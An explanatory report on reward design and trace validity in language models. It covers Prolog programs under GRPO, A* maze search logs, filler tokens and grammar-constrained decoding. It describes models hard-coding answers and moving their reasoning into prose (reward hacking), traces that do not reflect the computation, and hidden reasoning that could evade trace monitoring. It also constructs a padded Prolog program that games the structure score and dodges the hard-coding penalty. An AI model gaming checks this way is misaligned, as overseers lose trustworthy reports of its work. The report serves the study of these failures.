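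If all eight answers are wrong, suite 1 still gives a higher reward for returning a number than for returning none. When six rollouts return a wrong number and two return nothing, the advantages are again +0.58 for the six and −1.73 for the two. The simplest way to return a number is to write one into the program.

### What happened to the programs

Besides accuracy, Mellgren and colleagues report structural validity. They call a program structurally valid if it has at least one predicate other than "solve" and at least one constraint, which is an equation in curly braces. This measures only the program's form, so a structurally valid program can still have incorrect steps.

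In single-try testing, each model writes one program per problem. In multiple-try testing, it writes up to 20 and stops at the first that returns a number, right or wrong. Retrying therefore helps when a program doesn't run, but not when it returns the wrong number.

The table gives accuracy and then structural validity, both in per cent of the 375 validation problems.

| Prompt | Tries | Suite 1 | Suite 3 |
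|---|---|---|---|
| SP-Base | single | 77.87 / 0.00 | 82.67 / 0.27 |
| SP-Base | multiple | 85.33 / 0.27 | 82.93 / 0.00 |
| SP-Struct | single | 85.33 / 1.07 | 64.27 / 66.93 |
| SP-Struct | multiple | 89.87 / 1.60 | 83.73 / 89.60 |
| SP-Declare | single | 34.40 / 49.60 | 26.27 / 42.40 |
| SP-Declare | multiple | 66.93 / 94.67 | 62.40 / 90.40 |
| SP-Reflect | single | 74.40 / 0.80 | 72.00 / 76.27 |
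| SP-Reflect | multiple | 88.53 / 1.33 | 87.73 / 91.47 |

The most accurate combination, SP-Struct with suite 1 and multiple tries, produced only 6 structurally valid programs out of 375, even though its prompt included an instruction to put constants and intermediate values in predicates. The researchers found from the logs that this happened because the model did its intermediate reasoning in prose and left only the last step to Prolog.

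The model could write more structure. As a baseline, Mellgren and colleagues trained the same model to imitate the reference programs, without reinforcement learning. With SP-Struct and a single attempt, 64.27% of its programs were structurally valid, but only 21.60% of its answers were right. The paper gives no figures for the model before any training, so we can't tell whether GRPO made it write less structure or just failed to make it write more.

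Suite 2 made little difference to structural validity, which stayed at or below 3.20% with SP-Base, SP-Struct and SP-Reflect. So rewarding the model for resembling the reference program did not lead it to include that program's facts and equations.

### Is there a trade-off between accuracy and auditability?

In the abstract of their July 2026 version, Mellgren and colleagues describe a trade-off. Models rewarded for correctness alone move the reasoning into prose, while models rewarded for structure write fully auditable programs but lose accuracy. The researchers interpret this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what the designers wanted.

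The SP-Struct results fit this description. With multiple tries, going from suite 1 to suite 3 raised structural validity by 88 points and lowered accuracy by about 6 points (23 problems). With a single try, accuracy fell by 21 points.

SP-Reflect has hardly any trade-off between structural validity and accuracy. With multiple tries, structural validity rose by 90 points while accuracy fell by 0.8 points, or 3 problems out of 375. With a single try, accuracy fell by 2.4 points, or 9 problems. At these accuracies, chance could easily produce differences of this size in a sample of 375.

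*Rubric as Reward* reports a similar pattern in logical reasoning. It compares five reward conditions for training the same Qwen model with GRPO. Some conditions produced almost the same accuracy but reasoning of very different quality, so accuracy is a poor guide to how a reward has changed the traces.

The other two prompts don't show a trade-off between the suites. With SP-Declare, suite 3 lowered both accuracy and structural validity. With SP-Base, single-try accuracy was higher under suite 3, and structural validity stayed near zero under every suite, as expected from a template that asks for a literal number.

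A developer could also choose the prompt and the suite together. With multiple tries, SP-Reflect with suite 3 scores 87.73%, about 2 points below the best score without structure (89.87%), and its structural validity is 91.47%. With a single try, the gap grows to about 13 points, with SP-Reflect and suite 3 at 72.00% and the best unstructured score at 85.33%.

Much of the loss in single-try accuracy seems to come from programs that do not run. For SP-Struct with suite 3, retrying raised accuracy by 19 points, compared with less than 5 under suite 1. Retrying stops once a program returns a number, so most of the additional right answers must come from problems where a single program failed to return a number. Structured programs in this experiment were harder to run but nearly as accurate when they did run.

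Two statements in the paper's text do not match its results table. The first is that suite 3 raised SP-Declare's structural validity from 49.60% to 94.67%. In the table, both figures belong to suite 1, the first with a single try and the second with multiple tries, so the improvement comes from retrying and not from the reward. The corresponding figures for suite 3 are lower. The second statement is that suite 1 consistently gives the highest accuracy, but it does so in only five of the eight combinations of prompt and test method.

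"Reward hacking" is also a slightly misleading name for what happened under suite 1. That suite does not reward doing the calculation in Prolog, so the model received full marks without doing it and had no need to exploit a weakness in a structure checker.

### Other prompts that ask for a constant

Mellgren and colleagues also let the models call Prolog during the conversation and correct their programs. If a program returned no number, the software sent a message asking the model to reflect, recalculate and fit its program to a template ending in `{X = final_number}`. Like SP-Base, this message suggests hard-coding the answer when a program does not run.

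One example concerns Michael, who has 36 pets. A quarter are dogs, half are cats and the rest are bunnies. The model first wrote a program with separate predicates for dogs, cats and bunnies, one of which called itself forever. After the message, it wrote:

```
solve(X) :-
    {X = 36 - (0.25 * 36 + 0.50 * 36)}.
```

This returns 9, the right answer. Despite the template, the model kept the calculation in the program.

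In suite 1, when the model received a repair message and could correct its programs, structural validity was lower than with plain retries for SP-Declare (about 73% versus 94.67%), but higher for SP-Struct (5 to 6% versus 1.60%) and SP-Reflect (about 10% versus 1.33%). The correction method also changed the prompt in other ways, so the repair message template may not explain the fall for SP-Declare.

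A third prompt requires even less calculation. To see whether the training carried over to other subjects, Mellgren and colleagues tested the model on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-STEM and MMLU-Pro. The prompt told the model to choose an option in its reasoning and then write a program that sets X to that option's number. The best scores were 58.13% and 30.67%, close to those of some models with 7 billion parameters given five worked examples. But because the program only has to pass on a choice the model has already made, the scores are weak evidence of how well the model reasons in Prolog.

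### The structure score and the hard-coding penalty

For suite 3, Mellgren and colleagues wrote a script that counts two things in each program: P, the number of predicates other than "solve", and C, the number of constraints in curly braces. The structure score is:

S = min(0.25 × P, 0.75) + min(0.30 × C, 0.90)

The maximum is 1.65, for three predicates and three constraints. The caps stop a model from earning more by adding further clauses.

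The hard-coding penalty multiplies the score by 0.2 if the "solve" rule matches one of two patterns:

```
solve(...) :- ... = <number>.
solve(...) :- {... = <number>}.
```

The cake program matches the first pattern, but the penalty has no effect because the program has no extra predicates or constraints and so scores 0. If `C = 10` were in braces, the program would have one constraint, and the penalty would reduce its score from 0.30 to 0.06.

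The script only counts predicates and constraints, so it can reject a program that does the calculation and accept one that doesn't work. The corrected program for Michael's pets contains all the arithmetic but is structurally invalid because its only predicate is "solve". The version that called itself forever is structurally valid because it had three extra predicates and one constraint. We therefore can't infer from low structural validity how many programs were hard-coded. Some of the 369 structurally invalid programs from SP-Struct with suite 1 may have done the arithmetic in a single line.

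Structural validity also doesn't guarantee that the facts are right. The paper includes a program by an SP-Declare model for a problem about Walter, who spends three quarters of his weekly wages on school. The program stores his days, hours, wage and the fraction as four facts and multiplies them to get the right answer, $75. But the model wrote "Walter" with a capital letter, which makes it a variable in Prolog, so the fact about his wage literally means that everything earns $5 an hour. This error doesn't affect the answer in a problem about one person, but an auditor in law or health care would want to know about it.

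### A program that escapes the penalty

The following program was made up for this report, and the paper's figures do not show that a model wrote one like it.

```
:- use_module(library(clpq)).
cakes_left(10).
solve(C) :-
    cakes_left(N),
    { C = N }.
```

The first line after the library import stores the finished answer as a fact. The "solve" rule looks it up and copies it into C, so Prolog returns 10.

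This program is structurally valid under the stated rules because it has one predicate besides "solve" and one constraint. It also avoids the penalty, because both patterns require a number after an equals sign in the "solve" rule. Here, the variable N follows the equals sign, and the number 10 is in a fact outside the rule.

Its structure score is 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55, a third of the maximum, but padding can raise it. Adding two facts that the rule never uses, `total(60).` and `baked(30).`, brings the number of predicates to three. Replacing the single constraint with `{ A = N }`, `{ B = A }` and `{ C = B }` brings the number of constraints to three.

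| Program | P | C | Structure score | Share of maximum | Structurally valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake program as the model wrote it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | no |
| Corrected program for Michael's pets | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 18% | no |
| Constructed program with the answer as a fact | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 33% | yes |
| Program for Walter's wages | 4 | 1 | 1.05 | 64% | yes |
| Constructed program that calculates the cakes | 1 | 3 | 1.15 | 70% | yes |
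| Constructed program with the answer as a fact, padded | 3 | 3 | 1.65 | 100% | yes |

The padded program gets a higher structure score than the program that solves the problem. Both would receive the full correctness reward as well.

Rerunning each program with a different input would tell them apart. If `total(60)` becomes `total(120)`, the calculating program correctly returns 20, but the padded program still returns 10 because only the fact that contains the answer affects its result. The unpadded program has no input to change, which is a sign that it contains no calculation.

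A hard-coded program is decorative in the sense that it contains no reasoning that could affect the result. Changing 10 to 12 in the cake program does change the output, but only because the edit overwrites the answer itself.

The results for SP-Struct give some evidence that the structure under suite 3 was real. A stored answer almost always runs, so if the model had learned to store answers as facts, its programs would rarely have failed and retrying would have helped little. Instead, retrying helped it far more under suite 3 than under suite 1. The reward for resembling the reference program, which has its largest weight early in training, also pushes the model towards facts taken from the problem.

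The evidence for SP-Reflect is weaker. Retrying raised its accuracy by about 16 points under suite 3, but also by 14 under suite 1, so the failures are not a sign of more calculation in Prolog. Only 26.13% of its programs counted as similar to the references, although 91.47% were structurally valid. (All but one of the 24 similarity figures in the paper's results table correspond to a whole number of programs out of 375, so they are probably shares above some threshold, not averages.) A program can differ from the reference and still calculate the answer properly, but someone would have to read these programs or rerun them with other inputs before calling them "fully auditable".

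### The prose may still matter

Even when the program is decorative, the model may have used written reasoning to reach its answer. In the cake problem, the prose contains every intermediate result, and the model could read them when it wrote the constant. If someone changed the last line of the prose from 10 to 12, the model might well write `C = 12`. That would show that the answer depends on the prose and that the program only repeats it. The experiments did not include such a test, so this is likely but unproven.

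The prose is better than nothing for a reader who wants to check the solution. But Mellgren and colleagues turned to Prolog because they did not trust prose to reflect how a model reaches its answer, and under suite 1 the model moved the reasoning back into prose.

Another study of GRPO and Prolog gives some indirect evidence that the prose helps. In *From Reasoning to Code*, Pennino, Raimondi and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K. Their format has separate sections for reasoning, code and the query that starts the program. During training, the largest model's outputs got shorter and its accuracy fell. With one worked example in the prompt, at least one of the four programs it wrote for each problem was right on 81.4% of problems before training and 67.2% after 1,500 steps.

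The researchers then added a reward for reasoning sections of roughly 90 to 130 tokens. The share after 1,500 steps was 85.6% with this reward, and 89.3% when they also removed the KL penalty. Longer prose was associated with more correct programs, but a length reward can change a model in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than altering the prose and checking whether the constant changes.

Pennino and colleagues also treat wrong numbers much more severely than suite 1 does:

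| Result of running the program | Mellgren and colleagues, suite 1 | Pennino and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Right number | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Wrong number | +1.0 | −1.0 |

The rewards deduct 0.5 for a syntax error and 0.1 if the program returns nothing within five seconds. A wrong answer scores lowest, so a model has no reason to write an arbitrary number just to return something.

Pennino and colleagues still found hard-coding. They mark one of their sample programs as merely hard-coding the final value, and they report that smaller models often wrote values directly into their programs instead of general logic, but they do not give a rate. A harsher penalty for wrong numbers discourages guessing, but if the model has already worked out the right number in prose, a program that only repeats it still gets the full reward.

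## Search traces that parse but do not describe a search

A script that counts facts and equations can't determine whether a Prolog program solves the problem. A program can check every step of a search through a maze, because the rules of the search determine which steps are legal. Valmeekam and colleagues trained small models to write a log of such a search before giving a route, then replayed the logs to check whether they were valid.

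The models used the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture with a vocabulary of only 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. Their parameters started at random values, so the models had never processed ordinary text. They learned the form of the search logs by imitating 500,000 training examples, each consisting of a maze on a 30 × 30 grid, a search log and a route to the goal.

### A search written as a log

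The logs came from A*, a standard algorithm for finding a shortest path. For every cell it reaches, A* calculates g, the number of steps from the start, and h, an estimate of the steps left. Here h is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. It repeatedly takes the open cell with the lowest g + h, moves it to the closed list and adds its free neighbours to the open list. Once it closes the goal, it follows its steps back to recover the route.

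A "create" line in the log records that a cell joined the open list, and a "close" line records that it moved to the closed list. Each line gives the cell's two coordinates, then g and h with a "c" in front. Take a made-up grid four cells wide and two high, with the start at (1, 0), the goal at (3, 0) and walls at (1, 1) and (2, 1). The log is:

```
create 1 0 c0 c2
close 1 0 c0 c2
create 0 0 c1 c3
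create 2 0 c1 c1
close 2 0 c1 c1
create 3 0 c2 c0
close 3 0 c2 c0
```

After closing the start, A* has two cells to choose from. The sum g + h is 4 for (0, 0) and 2 for (2, 0), so A* closes (2, 0) and never explores (0, 0).

Suppose a model wrote this as its fifth line instead:

```
close 3 1 c3 c1
```

The line parses, the cell it names is free, and both numbers are correct, since (3, 1) is three steps from the start and one from the goal. But no earlier line created (3, 1), so it is not on the open list and A* could not have closed it.

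The validator that Valmeekam and colleagues wrote catches such lines by keeping its own open and closed lists as it reads the log. It reports the first error it finds:

| Error | Problem |
|---|---|
| Parsing error | A line is not a well-formed "create" or "close" entry |
| Wall exploration | A line refers to a wall |
| Invalid neighbour | A line creates a cell that is not next to the last closed cell |
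| Already closed | A line closes a cell for the second time |
| Not in open list | A line closes a cell that is not on the open list |
| Goal not reached | The log ends without closing the goal |
| Trace-plan mismatch | The log is legal, but the model's route differs from the one the log leads to |

A format checker would catch only parsing errors. The validator marks a whole log invalid if a single line is illegal, and the logs in one of the training sets had between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens. But Valmeekam and colleagues did not test whether logs or routes were optimal, so a log may pass even if it closes cells in a poor order.

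### Valid logs on familiar mazes

The researchers trained one model on mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm, which have no loops, and another on cave-like mazes in the style of Searchformer, an earlier project that trained models on A* logs. They tested both models on five kinds of maze, using 1,000 new mazes of each kind.

The Wilson model solved 79.9% of new Wilson mazes, and valid logs preceded 97.7% of its correct routes. The Searchformer-style model solved 56.2% of new mazes of its own kind, and valid logs preceded 81.1% of its correct routes.

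Validity fell on harder mazes. In a separate experiment with 50,000 training mazes, 87.9% of the logs that preceded correct routes were valid when the test mazes were as hard as the training mazes. On the hardest test mazes, where A* needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, 51.8% were valid.

The length of the logs also stopped reflecting the search. The rank correlation between the length of the Wilson model's logs and the length of A*'s was 0.98 on Wilson mazes but 0.02 on Searchformer-style mazes. The model was also tested on 100 grids with the start and goal in open space, which A* solves almost at once. It solved 5 of them and often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

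### Logs from other mazes

In the next experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the logs among the training examples, so each maze kept its correct route but came with the log of an unrelated maze. The table gives the percentage of test mazes solved after training on Wilson mazes. Wilson, Kruskal and DFS mazes have no loops, while Drunkard mazes are cave-like.

| Logs in training | Wilson | Kruskal | DFS | Drunkard | Searchformer-style |
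|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| From other mazes | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |

The swapped model produced no valid logs. It typically began by closing a cell other than the start or by exploring a wall. Yet it solved slightly more Wilson mazes than the model with correct logs, and over eight times as many as the model with no logs.

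With Searchformer-style training mazes, the gap was much wider. The swapped model solved 89.1% of new mazes of that kind, compared with 56.2% for the model with correct logs. Second runs with different random starting values gave 86.8% and 64.9%, respectively. The paper reports no result for training on these mazes without logs, so it is unclear how much either kind of log helped.

Parsing errors were also less common in the swapped models' logs. They occurred in 10% of the swapped Wilson model's logs, compared with 36% for the model with correct logs, and in 4% compared with 31% for the Searchformer-style models. A format checker would therefore have scored the swapped models higher, even though their logs never described the right maze.

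Training on a mix of correct and swapped logs gave worse results than training on either kind alone. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. That fits the result, but a more specific explanation is that a model trained on a mix has to learn both to follow the log and to ignore it.

### After reinforcement learning

The researchers then trained the models further with GRPO on 10,000 new mazes, rewarding the solution and not the log. The table shows results on each model's own kind of maze.

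| Model | Solved before | Solved after | Valid logs among correct routes, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct logs | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Wilson, swapped logs | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Searchformer-style, correct logs | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81.1% | 43.4% |
| Searchformer-style, swapped logs | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |

(The paper gives the Wilson model's starting validity as 97.7% in one table and 97.1% in another.)

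GRPO had quite different effects on the two models that began with correct logs. The Wilson model's logs stayed valid. The Searchformer-style model solved more mazes, but the net gain came from solutions with invalid logs. Multiplying the columns shows that the share of mazes it solved with a valid log rose from 45.6% before GRPO to 53.8% halfway through, then fell to 38.7% by the end. The share it solved with an invalid log rose throughout, from 10.6% to 28.6% and then to 50.4%.

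Across all the test mazes, this model's logs became better formed but less valid. Parsing errors fell from 31% to 22%, while the share of logs whose first error was closing a cell not on the open list rose from 18% to 40%.

The results show what can happen to a form that a model has already learned by imitation. They do not test a format reward, because none of the runs had one. The logs stayed valid even though the answer reward did not directly reward validity.

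Validity also varied between training runs. The paper lists a pre-GRPO validity of 58.9% for the second Searchformer-style run, compared with 81.1% for the first. The 58.9% may be mislabelled, because all the validity figures for this run lie just below the accuracy figures, as they would if they were shares of all mazes rather than of correct routes. In that case, validity among correct routes would be about 91%. Either way, the 38-point drop under GRPO is larger than the difference between the runs.

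### What an invalid log may still do

A model that closes one cell out of turn may still follow the rest of its log to the goal, so the 43.4% doesn't mean that the Searchformer-style model ignored more than half of its logs. A valid log doesn't prove that the model used it, either. In 8% of the Wilson model's responses and 7% of the Searchformer-style model's, the log was a legal search but the model then gave a different route.

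The swapped logs are a harder case. Reading one would teach a person nothing about the maze in question, so the logs are false as descriptions. But the network may compute the route internally while it generates them, so the logs may help even if their words don't matter.

The logs may also have helped the network during training, for example by showing which cells are neighbours, but contribute little when it solves a new maze. Cutting the logs short and swapping them at test time would help distinguish these explanations, but Valmeekam and colleagues do not report such a test.

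The researchers repeated the training comparison with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, using logs in plain English. It solved 99.7% of Wilson mazes without logs and 98.0% with swapped logs, which left almost no room to see whether logs help. The researchers suspect that its earlier training included mazes. On DFS mazes, it solved 78.2% without logs, 76.6% with swapped logs and 99.3% with correct ones. Correct logs therefore raised accuracy by about 21 points, although the paper describes the results as largely consistent with the main experiment. On Drunkard mazes, both kinds of log lowered accuracy, and the swapped ones lowered it more.

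### Filler tokens

The idea that meaningless text can help a network compute is older than the maze experiments. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a 34-million-parameter network on a puzzle called 3SUM. The puzzle is to decide whether any three strings in a list of short digit strings add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three strings qualify because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in 0.

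A written solution can list the sum of every pair, so the network only has to look for a third string that cancels one of them. Pfau and colleagues replaced these sums with a row of dots. The network still reached 100% accuracy, while versions that had to answer immediately failed on the longer lists despite five times as much training. The dots help because the network can calculate one pair's sum at each dot and compare all the results at the end.

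This worked only when the training data included written solutions that split the work into independent pieces. Solutions in which each step depended on an earlier result, as steps in human solutions usually do, were not enough.

Filler tokens also have a theoretical limit, because they allow more calculations in parallel but don't let the network use the result of one written step in the next. Pfau and colleagues explain that a transformer with filler tokens can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input. Deciding whether two points in a network of links are connected, as in finding a way through a maze, is thought to lie outside that class, though a transformer can solve it with a long enough written trace. But the limit concerns inputs of unlimited size, so it doesn't rule out a model solving 30 × 30 mazes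 with filler alone.

Some larger models benefit from filler without special training, although 2023 tests on commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 found no benefit. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put dots or counting sequences between a question and its answer. On small systems of equations, DeepSeek V3 improved from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. On questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, DeepSeek V3 improved from 54% to about 72%. Qwen 3 480B gained a little on one task and nothing on addition.

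Brauer and colleagues then ran the kind of test that the maze study lacks. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the network's internal values at the dots from one question into the other, leaving the visible text unchanged. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the candidates for the second, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The internal values at the dots therefore affected the answer, although the dots themselves meant nothing.

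The same paper describes a way to read such hidden work. It converts the internal values at each dot into the nearest words or numbers, then uses another model to pick out the likely intermediate results. The method recovered these results in 82 to 94% of cases. The tasks had one or two clear intermediate values, so the figures may not hold for a long search.

### Swapped traces on word problems

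Swapped logs do not work on every task. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained models with 124 million parameters on iGSM, a collection of artificial word problems. A typical problem describes how many animals live in each habitat and how many organs each animal has, then asks for a total. A program can check a whole trace against the quantities each step should use.

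The models were trained on problems with up to 15 operations. The table gives accuracy in per cent. A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%.

| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| From other problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
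| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |

Whatever they contributed on mazes, traces from other problems were no better here than no traces, and they were slightly worse on problems within the training range. The swapped model's 81.7% comes mostly from short problems that the network can solve unaided.

The scrambled traces show more clearly that an invalid trace can be useful. The models learned to write a jumbled opening followed by orderly sentences, so no trace passed the checker. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model still solved three times as many 15-operation problems as the model with no trace. The traces kept much of their meaning because the jumbled part contained the right names and numbers and the rest was intact.

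Even the model trained only on correct traces wrote invalid ones when the problems got harder. Among its correct answers, the share with an invalid trace was 0.5% at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. At 23 operations, about half of these invalid traces had correct syntax and arithmetic, and nearly all of that half used the wrong quantity in some step. Some of these errors may be harmless. In the paper's example, two quantities equal 21, so a step that adds the wrong one gets the right number but still fails the check.

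### Do the traces mean anything?

Kambhampati and colleagues, a group that includes most of the maze researchers, subtitled their position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* They don't claim that a trace can never make sense to a reader. Their view is that it need not, and that when it does, the reason may be that the training data contained similar text. They suggest thinking of a trace as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write because it makes success more likely:

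P(success with task + added text) > P(success with task alone)

This condition doesn't require the added text to be readable. It applies to a row of dots as well as to a correct calculation, so it is hard to refute, but we also can't use it to determine which of the two a given trace resembles.

It is therefore better to check an answer with a separate verifier than to judge it by its trace. Kambhampati and colleagues cite one of their own studies, in which people who saw a trace or its summary became more likely to accept wrong answers. They also consider it unwise to rely on traces for safety monitoring in critical settings.

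Puduppully and colleagues, who include Kambhampati, rightly draw a more limited conclusion from the word-problem results. They write that the meaning of traces does seem to matter for generalization, since correct traces raised accuracy on 20-operation problems from 18% to 83%. But they object to treating a trace as a direct measurement of the model's internal reasoning, especially on problems unlike those in training.

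Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, accept that a trace is not a faithful explanation and try to describe what it is. They compare the model to a person who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to a whiteboard each time. The words on the board let the person continue the work, but they needn't record every calculation and may be in a private code.

Their numerical example is a procedure that computes the Catalan numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, each from the ones before it. If the procedure added 10 to every number it wrote and subtracted 10 whenever it read one, it would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. Every entry would be the wrong Catalan number, but changing any of them would still change the result.

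A common defence of monitoring is that models struggle to evade a monitor when they need a written trace to do the task, which Scott Emmons and others found in work cited by Brauer and colleagues. The limit on filler tokens supports part of that argument, because a model that has to build one step on another must put some information into its words. The Catalan example shows why that information could still be unreadable. A validator would reject the shifted numbers just as it rejects the swapped maze logs, although the answer depends on what is written in the Catalan example and may not in the maze logs.

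## Grammar-constrained decoding: how it works and what it guarantees

Grammar-constrained decoding blocks malformed text as the model writes each token, whereas the maze validator could reject an illegal search log only after the model had written it. Researchers disagree about whether this constraint makes models reason worse.

### Blocking tokens one at a time

A formal grammar is a set of rules that define which strings are allowed. This small one is for problems like the baker's rolls:

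```
output → steps "answer " number
steps  → step | step steps
step   → number op number " = " number "; "
op     → " + " | " − " | " × "
number → digit | digit number
digit  → "0" | "1" | ... | "9"
```

A grammar's language is the set of strings it allows. The language of this grammar includes "6 × 8 = 48; 48 − 15 = 33; answer 33" but not "The baker has 33 rolls left".

Before the model starts writing, the software compiles the grammar into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them as characters arrive. The current state determines which characters may come next, so after "6 × 8 = 48", the next character must be another digit or a semicolon. Formats with unlimited nesting, such as JSON lists inside other lists, also need a stack to track open brackets. If the developer supplies a JSON schema, the software first translates it into a grammar or an automaton.

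The model then generates text in its usual loop, but the software changes the probabilities before each draw. It finds the tokens that could still lead to an allowed output, sets the probability of every other token to 0, and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, Z:

q(v) = p(v) ÷ Z if token v is allowed
q(v) = 0 otherwise

The decoder samples a token from q, moves the automaton to its new state and repeats. It allows the end-of-output token only when the text so far is a complete string in the language.

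The table shows invented probabilities for the token after "6 × 8 = 48". The allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.55.

| Next token | Model's probability p | Allowed? | New probability q |
|---|---|---|---|
| "; " | 0.50 | yes | 0.91 |
| ", so" | 0.30 | no | 0 |
| " rolls" | 0.15 | no | 0 |
| "0" | 0.05 | yes | 0.09 |

The last token would turn 48 into 480, which is wrong but well-formed, and blocking the other tokens makes this mistake almost twice as likely.

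In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), an incremental parser reads the unfinished output and returns the tokens that the grammar allows next. The method works with any rule for choosing the next token, but it needs the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. OpenAI's API did not provide these at the time, so outside developers could not apply the method to OpenAI's models until it offered schema enforcement itself.

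Finding the allowed tokens takes extra computation. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) notes that for deterministic grammars, which parsers can process without guessing, the total work grows only in proportion to the length of the output.

### Tokens that don't match the grammar's symbols

A model's tokens often don't line up with the grammar's symbols. One token might be "48;", which completes a number and begins the separator. A single symbol can also take several tokens.

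*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a language for logical formulas, which has the operators "bvand", "bvlshr" and "bvor". After the model writes an opening bracket, then "b", then "v", the parser is still where it was after the bracket because it advances only when an operator is complete. But the lexer, which groups characters into symbols, has stored "bv", which is enough to determine that all three operators are still possible. The decoder can therefore allow "a", "l" or "o" and block "x".

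*Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) uses a transducer, an automaton that produces output as it reads, to convert tokens into their characters. Developers can combine it with the grammar's automaton, which reads characters, to get a single automaton that reads tokens directly.

Allowing only tokens that match whole symbols would be simpler, but it would block the token "48;" and force the model to write its text in tokens it rarely uses.

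### The guarantee and its exceptions

If the software identifies the allowed tokens correctly, every completed output conforms to the grammar. This holds for any question and any model, even one with random parameters.

An output is complete once the model writes the token that ends it, but the decoder does not ensure that the model ever writes that token. The example grammar allows numbers of any length, so a model could keep writing digits until it reached its length limit. The result would be only the beginning of an allowed string and would not parse.

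Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six models with published parameters, known as open-weight models, on mathematics, science and logic questions. They describe constrained output as valid by construction, but their measured rates are below 100%:

| Format | Valid outputs, format requested in the prompt | Valid outputs, grammar also enforced |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 65.0% | 96.2% |
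| XML | 60.7% | 97.0% |
| Markdown | 46.5% | 94.3% |
| LaTeX | 50.5% | 81.4% |

In *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), models translated English arguments into formal logic under a grammar, with a limit of 800 tokens. About 12% of one model's translations did not compile. Its outputs averaged 776 tokens, so many probably reached the limit, which is a likely cause of these failures.

The software may also not support everything in a schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) tested six decoding frameworks and distinguished the schemas each framework accepts from those its outputs comply with. A framework that accepts a schema but ignores one of its requirements, such as a minimum length, can produce an output that the schema forbids. A programming error in the decoder can have the same effect.

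Even when the software works, it enforces the grammar as written, including any oversights. In the XML grammar that Lee and colleagues used for mathematics, the reasoning section can contain any characters except angle brackets. This keeps the tags unambiguous but also prevents a model from writing "x < 5" in its working.

### Why blocking tokens differs from sampling valid outputs

The decoder checks whether a token can lead to a valid output, but not how likely the model is to produce one after that token. Suppose a model can start its output in two ways, A and B. The third column gives the chance that the model, without the constraint, would produce a valid output after each start.

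| Start | Probability of the start | Chance of a valid ending | Probability of a valid output with this start | Share under constrained decoding | Share of the model's valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 90% | 9% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 10% | 91% |

Both starts can lead to a valid output, so the decoder blocks neither and the model picks A 90% of the time. It must then follow one of the few valid continuations of A, which it would almost never have chosen without the constraint. If we sampled without the constraint and discarded the invalid outputs, only 0.009 ÷ 0.099, or about 9%, of the remaining ones would start with A.

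To sample from the model's own valid outputs, the decoder would have to weight each token by what follows it. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact rule:

correct probability of v = p(v) × h(text so far + v) ÷ h(text so far)

Here h is the probability that the model will produce a valid output if it continues from that point without constraints. Constrained decoding in effect replaces h with 1 if a valid ending is still possible and with 0 if not. Calculating h exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is impractical for a large model.

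Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem on the language model Mixtral-8x7B in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. When they asked it for a string of 0s and 1s ending in 1, it succeeded about 90% of the time without constraints. They then imposed a grammar that allows any five-digit string starting with 1, but only one string starting with 0, which is 00000. Under this grammar, only 30% of the model's strings ended in 1. The model started with 0 about half the time and could then only produce 00000.

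Tuccio and colleagues call such a start a trap. In their illustration, a model's most likely next words are "great" and "huge", but the grammar allows neither. The model picks the most likely word that remains, "real", and ends up with "real disaster" when the correct output was "major success".

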